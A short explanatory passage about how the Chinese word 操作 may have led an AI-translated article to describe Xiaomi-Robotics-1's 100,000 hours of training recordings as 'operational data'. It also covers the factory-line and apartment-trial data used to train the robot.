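The misunderstanding may have started with the Chinese word 操作, which can mean either operating something or handling it. 辛 uses it for the recordings of people handling objects. Christa's article, an AI translation, calls the 100,000 hours "operational data", which sounds like the records of a running factory.

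Factory data probably did help the factory robots, since 钟 attributes part of the rise to 98% to data from the line. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has learned from its own work in the apartment trial, for which the team collected several hundred hours of extra data, according to 凤凰网. The data included remote control of the robot on site, people deliberately pushing it and moments when a person took over. The team also defined more than 20 skills and taught the model to recognise over 1,000 everyday objects. 凤凰网 describes a similar loop for the factory, in which data from the production line would train the next version of the model, so Christa's description may be accurate for a later model.
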